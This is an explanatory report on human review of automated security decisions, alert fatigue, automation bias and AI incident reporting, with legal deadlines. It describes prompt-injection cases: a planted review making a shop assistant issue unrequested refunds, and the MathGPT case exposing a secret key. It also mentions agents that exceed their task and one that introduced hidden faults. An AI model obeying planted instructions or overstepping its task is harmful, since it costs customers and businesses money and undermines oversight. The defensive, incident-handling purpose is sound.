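Anthropic has an established practice of banning accounts first and hearing objections later, and it publishes figures on this. No law or guide discussed here requires or recommends that AI developers do so. The first row below comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The ban figure in the second row comes from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and a blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, repeats the company's figures for appeals and reversals.

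| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals from January to June 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). For January to June 2026, Anthropic reports 11.4 million bans.

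The latest figure works out at about 63,000 bans a day. If a person spent one minute reviewing each ban before it took effect, the reviews would take 1,050 hours a day, or about 130 eight-hour shifts. Any case that required reading a conversation would take longer than a minute.

The share of appeals that succeed does not show how often bans are wrong overall, because people appealed against fewer than 4 per cent of bans in the second half of 2025. A spammer with hundreds of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal, and a wrongly banned customer may give up or move to a competitor. The 1,700 reversals are about 0.1 per cent of that period's bans. If the bans that nobody appealed had been wrong as often as Anthropic found the appealed ones to be, there would have been about 47,000 mistakes in total. The true number could be far from either figure, especially if the people who decide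 appeals also make mistakes. To measure the error rate, Anthropic would need to review a random sample of all bans.

The figures also cover more than attacks. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, reasons for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location. The totals illustrate how a large developer handles mistakes, but they cannot be used to measure the accuracy of its software because they do not separate bans that software imposed alone from those that a person approved.

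To appeal, a banned user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, and the company's safeguards team can then investigate. The shop should also keep its appeal form open to customers whose accounts it has suspended, because they must still be able to reach a person.

Whether a ban needs a person's approval also depends on how many people it affects. The blog post cites recent reports that a whole company can lose access to Anthropic's models at once. Banning a single free account automatically and hearing an appeal later is defensible. A ban that stops the work of several hundred employees is closer to taking a service offline, and a person should approve it first unless waiting would be clearly more dangerous.

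## Making human review reliable

Requiring a person to approve an action protects against mistakes only if that person might notice one and is free to refuse. Otherwise, the requirement causes delay without improving decisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally could not do what the policies required.

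### How review becomes a formality

Reviewers often have more cases than they can handle. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says that enterprises face more than 3,000 security alerts a day, and cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of security operations centre (SOC) teams could not keep up. Many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines it by the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false-positive rate and the decline in decision quality. A team has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds what its organisation can tolerate.

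The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, or act on incorrect advice from the software. The idea comes from older research on aviation and industrial control. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Bainbridge's observation, four decades ago, that reliable automation leaves people out of practice for the rare occasions when they must take over. Parasuraman and Manzey later found that both experts and novices become complacent.

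A confident tone makes wrong advice more persuasive. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 people who were not professional analysts judge emails or network traffic, alone and with a language model. The participants did better with the model, but they accepted its confident answers more readily whether or not the answers were correct. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants also corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction took extra work.

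Some reviewers cannot realistically reject the software's recommendations. If an organization ranks its analysts by cases closed per hour, an analyst who stops to question a recommendation drops in the ranking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding the software should not harm an analyst's career. Many reviewers also get no feedback, because an analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert may never hear about the attack.

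### What happens when the advice is wrong

The best experiment on security analysts is a randomised trial at Microsoft (Bono 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*), which asked 167 professional analysts to sort 25 emails each into malicious and harmless. One group of 52 worked without help. Another group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict and explanation for each email, with the emails it called malicious at the top of the queue. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order but did not know about the agent. Participants earned more for being fast and accurate.

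The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible explanation.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Correct without advice | Correct with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 83% | 54% |

When the agent wrongly labelled an email harmless, analysts who saw its advice missed the attack 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for those who did not see it. When the agent labelled an email malicious, its advice made no statistically significant difference, whether or not the label was correct. The analysts were therefore less careful when the agent labelled an email harmless, rather than approving all its advice by habit.

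Participants had some reason for this. Bono had told them that about 95 per cent of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. Analysts working alone recognised only 65 per cent of the harmless emails. The queue order may also explain part of the gap, because the missed attacks came late, among emails that really were harmless. Each participant saw only one error of each kind.

Bono concludes that a software agent should close the emails it considers harmless and analysts should review only the rest. Bono estimated the effect from the trial's results, assuming that 80 per cent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts were correct and that it found 80 per cent of the malicious emails. The estimated F1 score, which combines these two measures, rose from 0.53 for unaided analysts to 0.77. The share of attacks found did not change significantly.

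The harm from closing emails unread depends on how many of them are attacks. Suppose 120 of 1,000 emails are malicious and the agent is as accurate as Bono assumed. It labels 880 emails harmless, and 24 of those are attacks. Analysts who read all 880 with the agent's advice would catch about 13 of the 24 and raise about 120 false alarms. At a minute per email, the reading would take nearly 15 hours. The shop might reasonably decline to spend that time on phishing, but 24 in 880 is 2.7 per cent, more than ten times the limit it set for closing its own alerts unread. A quicker check is to give analysts a random sample of the closed emails without showing them the agent's verdicts.

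Researchers disagree about how strongly automation bias affects experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four. The evidence was much weaker where experts did realistic work from their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Bono's participants were also professionals doing a familiar kind of task, so expertise does not remove the problem.

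### Analysts at work

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study in a university's SOC. The researchers built an assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports, then compared its drafts with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 alerts. The analysts kept some or all of the text in 91 per cent of cases, but agreed with the assistant's verdict in only 67 per cent and kept its recommendation in 69 per cent. They deleted the proposed action from 34 reports and never added a stronger one.

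These analysts were clearly reading the drafts, since one of them caught an invented internet domain by asking the assistant where it came from. But judging by the published counts, they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Nobody independently re-examined the alerts, so those verdicts may all have been correct. Still, the pattern matches Bono's result, and it would be worth checking for first in any SOC that uses such an assistant.

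Human judgement without AI is also an imperfect standard. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own SOC. The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83 per cent), but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. One weak explanation was "action was prevented, it is OK".

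Vendors' figures are more favourable. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), which the Cloud Security Alliance produced with Dropzone AI, found that analysts using a Dropzone AI product finished simulated investigations 45 to 61 per cent faster and with 22 to 29 per cent higher accuracy. These averages do not rule out a serious loss of accuracy in the few cases where the product is wrong. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from SOCs in 17 organisations and found that their concern was shifting from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance.

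### A staffing sum

Suppose the shop's software requests 120 reviews a day and each takes 10 minutes.

- Work: 120 × 10 minutes = 20 hours
- Capacity: 2 analysts × 6 usable hours = 12 hours, or 72 reviews
- Left over: 120 − 72 = 48 reviews a day

After five days, 240 cases are waiting. The analysts could clear the queue by spending six minutes on each case instead of ten, but that wouldn't solve the problem, and the shop has better options.

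| Remedy | Example | Hours needed | Hours available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alerts | Correct a rule that causes 50 false alerts | 11.7 | 12 | The corrected rule may miss attacks |
| Grouping | Combine 120 alerts into 40 groups, at 15 minutes each | 10 | 12 | One mistake affects a whole group |
| Narrower approval rules | Let software take 60 easily reversed actions and review 6 of them | 11 | 12 | Most individual mistakes stand |
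| More staff | Hire two more analysts | 20 | 24 | Cost, and time to train them |

Narrowing the approval rules is usually the best first step, because it removes decisions that never needed a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes first blocking what is always forbidden, then allowing what is low-risk, and asking a person only about the rest. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its coding agent asked for 84 per cent fewer approvals when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access.

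Fewer approval requests do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote their own rules for when an agent had to ask permission saw fewer requests to approve actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of those actions. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that ran.

The team also needs spare capacity. With 11.7 hours of work and 12 hours of capacity, one busy day creates a backlog that takes weeks to clear. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Two analysts who can handle 72 reviews a day therefore still cannot guarantee an answer within 30 minutes at 3 a.m.

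### The approval screen

Suppose the shop's classifier flags a toaster review that seems to contain an instruction to the assistant. No unrequested refund has gone out. The software hides the review at once, which the shop's rules allow. It also proposes freezing refunds in case other reviews were planted too, but only 8 per cent of such alerts are real, so the freeze must be approved first. The analyst on duty should see something like this.

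| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The suspicious sentence, the 14 conversations in which the model read it, and the search that found no unrequested refund |
| Proposed action | Reduce the automatic refund limit from £100 to zero for every customer |
| Side effects | Employees must handle refunds, normally about 400 a day |
| Undo step | Restore the £100 limit, which took one minute in the last exercise |
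| Time limit | 30 minutes, ending at 14:40 |
| If nobody answers | The limit falls to £20 and the SOC manager gets a call |

The approval screen should describe what a command will do rather than show the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

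Reviewers should see evidence from its original source, because a language model's summary may be wrong. In the university SOC, analysts used the assistant for only three alerts in the first four weeks. Use rose sharply after Banstola and colleagues added automatic screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted, which let analysts check a finding without repeating the search.

The form of the explanation may also matter. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four kinds of explanation on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Accuracy was 65 per cent when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71 per cent with a written reason, 78 per cent with a statement of what would have changed the verdict, and 82 per cent with a confidence bar and an optional written reason. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether any of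 these was better than working without AI. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a deployed explanation tool that analysts seldom used and that did not improve their accuracy.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The shop's screen could show the evidence with the options "attack", "harmless" and "unclear", then reveal the proposed freeze and the classifier's score after the analyst has chosen. The analyst should also name the log entry that decided their choice, which is harder to do by habit than pressing a button. Both steps take time, so the shop should keep them for decisions that affect many customers.

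Rejecting the freeze should take no more clicks than approving it. The analyst also needs a way to modify the freeze, for instance by lowering the limit to £20. Someone has to test that a rejection blocks every route to the freeze, including a second playbook that might request it.

### When nobody answers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that an agent should pause if its user does not respond. This is sensible for an agent about to send an email but ambiguous for a security response, because if the software waits for a reply before applying the freeze, the assistant keeps paying refunds. SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* identifies this delay between an alert and an authorised action as the attacker's opportunity.

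To choose the default action when a review times out, the shop can use the threshold it has already worked out for stopping refunds, which is a 17 per cent chance that the alert is real. The toaster alert, at 8 per cent, is below the threshold, so the default should be to wait. An alert that has also passed the second check is above it, so the default should be to freeze. Using the same default for every alert would be wrong in one of these cases.

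If no reviewer responds overnight, a default that waits can let an attack continue until morning, and one that acts can leave honest customers without refunds for just as long. The shop's intermediate default, a £20 limit, reduces the largest possible loss per refund by four-fifths and still allows small refunds. An attacker can wait for a temporary freeze to expire, so the software should call someone before it lifts the block.

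### Measuring whether review works

The overturn rate is the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. A low rate is hard to interpret.

| | Attentive team | Inattentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations that the team rejects | 100% | 20% |
| Overturn rate | 2% | 2% |
| Mistakes that get through, per 1,000 | 0 | 80 |

Planted test cases can distinguish an attentive review team from an inattentive one. If the organisation secretly adds 50 recommendations it knows are wrong, the attentive team should reject nearly all of them and the inattentive team about ten. The test must also include correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

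The results also give an estimate of how often the software is wrong. Let *e* be the share of real recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of planted wrong ones that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of planted correct ones that they reject. Then

overturn rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

e = (overturn rate − f) ÷ (h − f)

Suppose reviewers overturn 3 per cent of automated responses. If they overturn 40 per cent of the wrong responses (*h*) and 1 per cent of the correct ones (*f*) in planted cases, the estimated share of automated responses that are wrong (*e*) is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.40 − 0.01), or about 5 per cent. Reviewers miss three-fifths of those mistakes. The estimate is reliable only if the planted cases are about as difficult as real ones.

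*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) combines both kinds of error in one score:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who guesses scores 0. One who catches half of the errors with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate scores about 1.6, and one who catches 90 per cent at the same false-alarm rate scores about 2.9. With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the score has a standard error of about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish those two reviewers but not two who are nearly equal. At four planted cases a day, the shop would need 50 working days to collect 200, and the tests would take 40 minutes of its analysts' time each day.

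The shop should test reviewers with wrong advice to leave refunds running as well as unnecessary freezes, because Bono's analysts were much worse at resisting false reassurance than false alarms. Staff should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. A planted approval must never reach the live payment system, and the tests should stop during a serious incident.

Time to decision is a useful warning sign. An analyst who approves freezes in 20 seconds when the evidence takes four minutes to read is not reading all of it. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers checked the work of a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of that difference may be the time it takes to find and fix a fault, so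 forcing everyone to wait longer might not help. Asking reviewers how sure they are works less well as a warning sign. The programmers had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault.

To measure how often analysts agree, the shop can send one case in twenty to a second analyst who does not know the first one's answer. Both should judge the case without seeing the software's recommendation, since they might otherwise agree only because they both followed it.

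### Exercises and training

*SAIBERSOC* (2020) injected artificial attacks into a SOC to detect whether a change in configuration altered analysts' performance. The shop could similarly run a refund-freeze exercise every three months on a copy of its systems. It would time each stage from the request, through the analyst's decision and the freeze, to the restored limit. In one exercise, the analyst on duty should be unreachable, to test the time-out and the call to the manager. In another, a manager should press for approval when the right decision is to refuse, because an analyst who has never refused a manager may not do so during a real attack.

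*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends regular practice without AI, training in the kinds of error to expect, and rotation between tasks. At the shop, each analyst could spend an hour a week tracing refunds by hand. Training has limits because the complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey described is hard to reduce through instruction. Complacency decreased when the automation's reliability varied, which is another reason to plant errors in ordinary work.

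Feedback should come soon and often. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers fixed 28 per cent of the hidden faults in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results, though practice may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure made them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they give some support for telling an analyst about a missed test case the same day and following it with more tests over the next few weeks, instead of waiting for an annual course.

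## What an incident report should contain and who must receive it

When an analyst approves a refund freeze, the approval goes into the shop's incident record with the evidence the analyst saw. Few people outside the SOC need the full record. A customer wants to know whether to pay the money back, a regulator wants to know who was harmed, and another shop's security team wants to know whether its own assistant has the same weakness.

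### Four documents for different readers

| Document | Main readers | Purpose | When the shop writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running incident record | Responders | Keeping track of facts, decisions and evidence | From the first alert until the case closes |
| First notification | Managers, regulators, suppliers | Letting the reader act or prepare | Within hours or days, with facts missing |
| Final report | Regulators, senior managers, auditors | Explaining the cause, the harm and the repairs | After the investigation |
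| Public account | Customers, other organisations | Telling people what happened and what to do | When they can act on it, and again once the facts are firm |

The running record should include theories that turned out to be wrong, because they explain why responders acted as they did. Reports to customers should omit these theories, which would only confuse them. The first notification can be half a page, because a short message on the first day asking the model's supplier to preserve its logs is more useful than a full explanation in the sixth week.

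A public account can also come in stages. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion first and published the detailed reconstruction eleven days later.

All four documents should take their figures from the running record. If people gather the numbers separately, the shop may tell a regulator that 11 customers received refunds and the press that 15 did.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, put the policy goal first among seven dimensions of a reporting system. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on that goal. It might be to supply enough detail to work out the cause, merely to identify a case that deserves investigation, or to help reveal patterns across many cases. This disagreement explains much of the variation between published templates.

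### CISA's checklist and the MathGPT case

CISA's playbook of January 2025 includes a checklist for organisations that choose to share information about an AI incident or vulnerability. The checklist is the most useful starting point for a SOC, because CISA wrote it with attacks in mind. One of the playbook's worked examples is MathGPT, a public web application that answered mathematics questions. It sent each question to the language model GPT-3, which wrote a short program. MathGPT then ran the program to get the answer.

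In January 2023 a researcher found that a suitably worded question could make the model write a program for another purpose. The researcher reached the server's settings, including the application's secret key for paid access to GPT-3, and showed that an attacker could make the application unavailable. After the researcher reported this, the teams responsible replaced the key and began filtering certain prompts. MITRE ATLAS lists this case too.

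The table arranges these facts under the checklist's headings and adds what another organisation would still want to know.

| Heading | Facts of the MathGPT case | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| Description and confidence | Prompt injection made the application run unintended code. Confidence is high, because the researcher demonstrated it | How often did the attack work? |
| Detection | The researcher reported it | Did any alert fire during the tests? |
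| Affected model and systems | GPT-3, the application and its server | Which version of the model was it? |
| Affected users | The owners, whose key was exposed | How many people used the application, and did it store their questions? |
| Wider impact | Other applications that run code written by a model may have the same weakness | Which ones share this application's code? |
| Mitigation | A new key and a filter on certain prompts | Can the code still reach the server's secrets? |
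| Attacker | A researcher who disclosed the finding | Had anyone else done it earlier? |
| Technical evidence | The sequence of steps and their results | What do the logs of prompts, programs and key use show? |
| Limits on sharing | None, since the case is public | |

"Replaced the key" is a good entry in an incident report because it names one action and someone can test whether the old key still works. "Filtered certain prompts" is weaker, because an attacker can reword a prompt. Readers who run similar applications need to know whether the owners also isolated the code from the server's secrets, which would limit the damage however the prompt was worded.

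The entry for the attacker is easy to misread, because one honest researcher reached the key but someone dishonest may have reached it earlier. The supplier's usage records for the key could help show whether that happened. Until someone has checked them, the report should list earlier misuse as "unknown" rather than "none".

CISA marks limits on sharing with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. RED restricts information to the named recipients. AMBER+STRICT lets recipients share it with people in their own organisation who need to know, and AMBER extends this to the organisation's clients. GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community, and CLEAR sets no limit. The shop could label its description of the attack GREEN and put the exact text of the review in an annex marked AMBER. The labels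 have no legal force, so the shop should ask a regulator how it treats them before relying on a label.

### How the templates differ

Four other templates have broader aims than CISA's checklist. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) contains 29 criteria, narrowed from 88. Ten of these appear in at least three of the four existing frameworks it examines, and the other 19 fill gaps. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes components for a mandatory reporting system. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is the EU's draft form for high-risk systems. Sidhu and colleagues compared these three templates before publishing their own in July 2026.

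| | Perset and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | European Commission | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Start and end | Start, end, detection, and when the company knew it had to report | Start, detection and end, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| Cause | Choice of links between system and incident, such as direct cause or human error | Technical and other factors, listed separately | Likely cause at first, root cause in the final report | Observed behaviour, then suspected factors |
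| Severity | Mandatory choice, from hazard to disaster | Seven factors but no overall rating | Type of serious harm and number of users | Numbers of people and economic damage, no rating |
| Near misses | Fall under "hazard" | A separate type of event | No field | No field |

The OECD's seven mandatory criteria are the title, the description, the system's link to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A valid report could therefore omit both the date and the name of the system. That is reasonable for a framework meant to let anyone report, since a member of the public may not know which model was used in a decision, but a SOC should make both fields compulsory.

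Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's form does not say whether "end date" means the day the system was repaired or the day the harm stopped. Their own template defines it as the return to normal functioning, which is clear but does not show how long people were being harmed. In the kettle case, the last wrongful refund, the containment and the return of automatic refunds could fall weeks apart, so the shop should record all three dates.

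Sidhu and colleagues usefully separate what a system did from the suspected causes. The reporter first describes only the system's visible behaviour, which for the shop would be "The assistant requested a refund that the customer had not asked for". "A review tricked the assistant" belongs in the later field for suspected factors, where an analyst can withdraw it if the cause turns out to be a fault in the payment software.

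None of the four templates has a separate field for the attacker. Dixon and Frase list data poisoning as a technical factor and abuse by users among the other factors, but whoever planted the kettle review may never have used the assistant. In Sidhu and colleagues' list, the attacker would come under "external factors". Their template is also the only one without a field for the organisation's response.

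Reports should also count the people harmed carefully, because they may not be the system's users. If an attacker interferes with a hospital's diagnostic model, for example, the user is a doctor but the person harmed is a patient. The Commission's form has a field for affected users, while Sidhu and colleagues count users and non-users separately.

Other parts of the Commission's form are worth copying. The reporter gives the expected date of the next report, lists reports already made under other laws, and states whether the company has reviewed its risk assessment. The form also includes a final report for incidents that turn out not to be reportable, so a company can report early and withdraw later. Its fields for serial, batch and firmware numbers suit a physical product better than an online assistant.

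An incident report should include the model's version. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether ten similar incidents reflect one bad release or a weakness that persists across versions. Agarwal and Nene found that neither of the two main public databases of AI incidents had a field for the model's version or for the incident's cause.

Dixon and Frase would make reporting of near misses compulsory. They argue that a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome and can reveal what prevented the harm. They would keep reporting voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event. The kettle case supports compulsory reporting of near misses, since the rejected refunds indicated that the £20 limit was the only effective safeguard.

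But the shop could have learned that from its own record. A compulsory report to a government would help only if someone there read it and warned other shops in time. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty to report adds work for reporters and authorities, particularly if people must review each report. The case is therefore stronger for recording every near miss internally than for sending each one to a regulator.

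### A minimum report for the shop

The table combines the most useful fields, filled in for the kettle attack with invented dates and amounts. The shop can complete the fields marked "At once" in the first notification, even if it later revises them. Those marked "Later" can wait.

| Field | When | First notification, 13 November 2026 | Final report, 27 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, version and type | At once | Incident 41, version 1, initial | Incident 41, version 3, final |
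| Contact | At once | SOC analyst on duty | Incident lead |
| Sharing limit | At once | TLP:AMBER | TLP:GREEN, with the review's text in an AMBER annex |
| Observed behaviour | At once | The assistant issued a refund that the customer had not requested | The assistant issued 11 such refunds in 220 conversations that included one review |
| Start | At once | 3 November (estimated) | 30 October (known) |
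| Detection | At once | 13 November, 09:40, from a customer's question | Unchanged |
| Containment | At once | 13 November, 10:05, by setting the refund limit to zero and hiding the review | Unchanged |
| End of harm | Later | Unknown | 12 November, the last wrongful refund |
| Service restored | Later | No | Partly; employees approve every refund |
| Affected systems | At once | Assistant (model version 4.1, system prompt v37), review store, payment system | Unchanged; no other system had used the review |
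| Technique | At once | Indirect prompt injection (suspected) | Indirect prompt injection, then AI agent tool invocation |
| People affected | At once | 1 customer known, at most 220 | 11 customers |
| Loss | At once | £64 known, at most £22,000 | £590 |
| Near misses | Later | Unknown | 4 refund requests that the payment system rejected |
| Severity | At once | High (provisional) | Medium |
| Attacker | Later | Unknown | Unknown; the shop has suspended the account that posted the review |
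| Cause | Later | Under investigation | The payment system accepted refunds that no customer had requested |
| Repairs | Later | None yet | Refunds now require a form that the assistant cannot fill in |
| Evidence | At once | Request record 7f3a91, copies of the reviews and search index | The same, with all 220 request records and the test results |
| Other reports | At once | None | Voluntary report to MITRE |
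| Next update | At once | 16 November | None planned |

The final entry in the cause field records the failure that the shop could repair, so a later reader has something to check. It leaves out the fact that the model followed the instructions in the review, because that weakness remains and the description and technique fields already cover it.

For an incident rated Low, the shop could fill in only the fields marked "at once" and add one line on how the case ended. If staff had to complete all 21 fields for every wrongful £20 refund, they would soon start copying answers from earlier reports.

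Customers' names should stay in the running record. An outside reader needs to know that 11 people received money and that the shop has contacted them.

### Stating uncertainty and correcting the report

Sidhu and colleagues propose marking each fact in an incident report as known, estimated or unknown. This takes little time and prevents the common mistake of misreading a blank field. A blank in the field for affected customers, for example, could mean that there were none, that nobody has counted them or that the analyst forgot to fill it in.

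An incident report should explain what each estimate is based on. If the first notification explains that the estimated loss of £22,000 is based on the largest possible refund in every conversation, readers can see that the true loss is probably much lower.

The phrase "no evidence of further refunds" needs the same care, because its meaning depends on how thoroughly someone looked. Suppose the logs of 20 of the 220 conversations are missing and the other 200 contain 11 wrongful refunds. At the same rate, the missing logs would contain about one more, and at worst each would contain one. The shop should report "11 confirmed, probably about 12, at most 31" and say that 20 logs are missing.

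Claims about the attacker need the most caution. The logs can show which account posted the review but not who wrote it, since someone may have stolen the account. The public report should not name the account's owner on that evidence.

Almost every first notification will contain mistakes, and the shop should correct them openly. Each version needs a number, and each correction should give the old entry, the new one and the reason. For the kettle case, a correction might read:

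> Version 2 (16 November) changes the incident's start date from 3 November (estimated) to 30 October (known). Version 1 used the date of the earliest refund the shop had paid, but a search of failed tool calls has since found four earlier requests that the payment system rejected.

The shop should send this version to everyone who received version 1 and keep both. Overwriting the first would make the decisions of 13 November look careless, even though the analyst acted sensibly on what was known at the time.

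An organisation's own investigation does not reveal every fact. Dixon and Frase recommend that an independent agency, similar to the US National Transportation Safety Board, investigate significant AI incidents. Such an agency could find, for example, that an operator relied too heavily on a system's advice, which the operator's employer may be reluctant to report.

### The main legal duties

A correction can also start a legal deadline. Suppose the shop learns at 11:00 on Monday 16 November that a second review made the assistant leak customers' addresses. Under EU or UK data-protection law, it would normally have until 11:00 on Thursday to notify the authority. The running record should therefore show when the shop learned each important fact, as well as when the event happened.

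| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
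| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | 1 January 2026 |
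| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, NIS2 | A significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National response team or cyber authority | October 2024, through national laws |
| EU, DORA | A major computer incident at a financial company | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after learning of it, with later reports | Financial supervisor | 17 January 2025 |
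| EU and UK data-protection law | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data-protection authority | May 2018 |
| US, CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation in critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | When CISA's final rule takes effect |

It is unclear when Article 73 starts to apply. The European Commission originally announced August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026 then postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in another chapter, but section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 73 probably binds no one until those rules apply, first to stand-alone systems and later to those built into products. A company whose system may already have caused a death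 should ask a lawyer instead of relying on this reasoning.

The recipient may also be hard to identify. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now exclusively supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also exclusively supervises AI systems built into online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large. The AI Office will receive serious-incident reports too. A provider should work out in advance which authority it answers to, because a two-day deadline leaves too little time to do so during an attack on a power grid.

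Article 73 also affects containment, because a provider must tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could hinder a later study of the causes. Copying the evidence before making changes helps to avoid hindering that study. The Article allows an incomplete first report, so a provider need not finish its investigation before the deadline.

The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act is binding. The code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission published a separate template for these reports on 4 November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records. Fear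 of liability is a poor reason to delay a report, because the Commission does not treat one as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

A bank whose AI system fails may be subject to both DORA and the AI Act. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the bank would need to file an additional report under the AI Act only if the incident involved fundamental rights, for example through discriminatory loan decisions.

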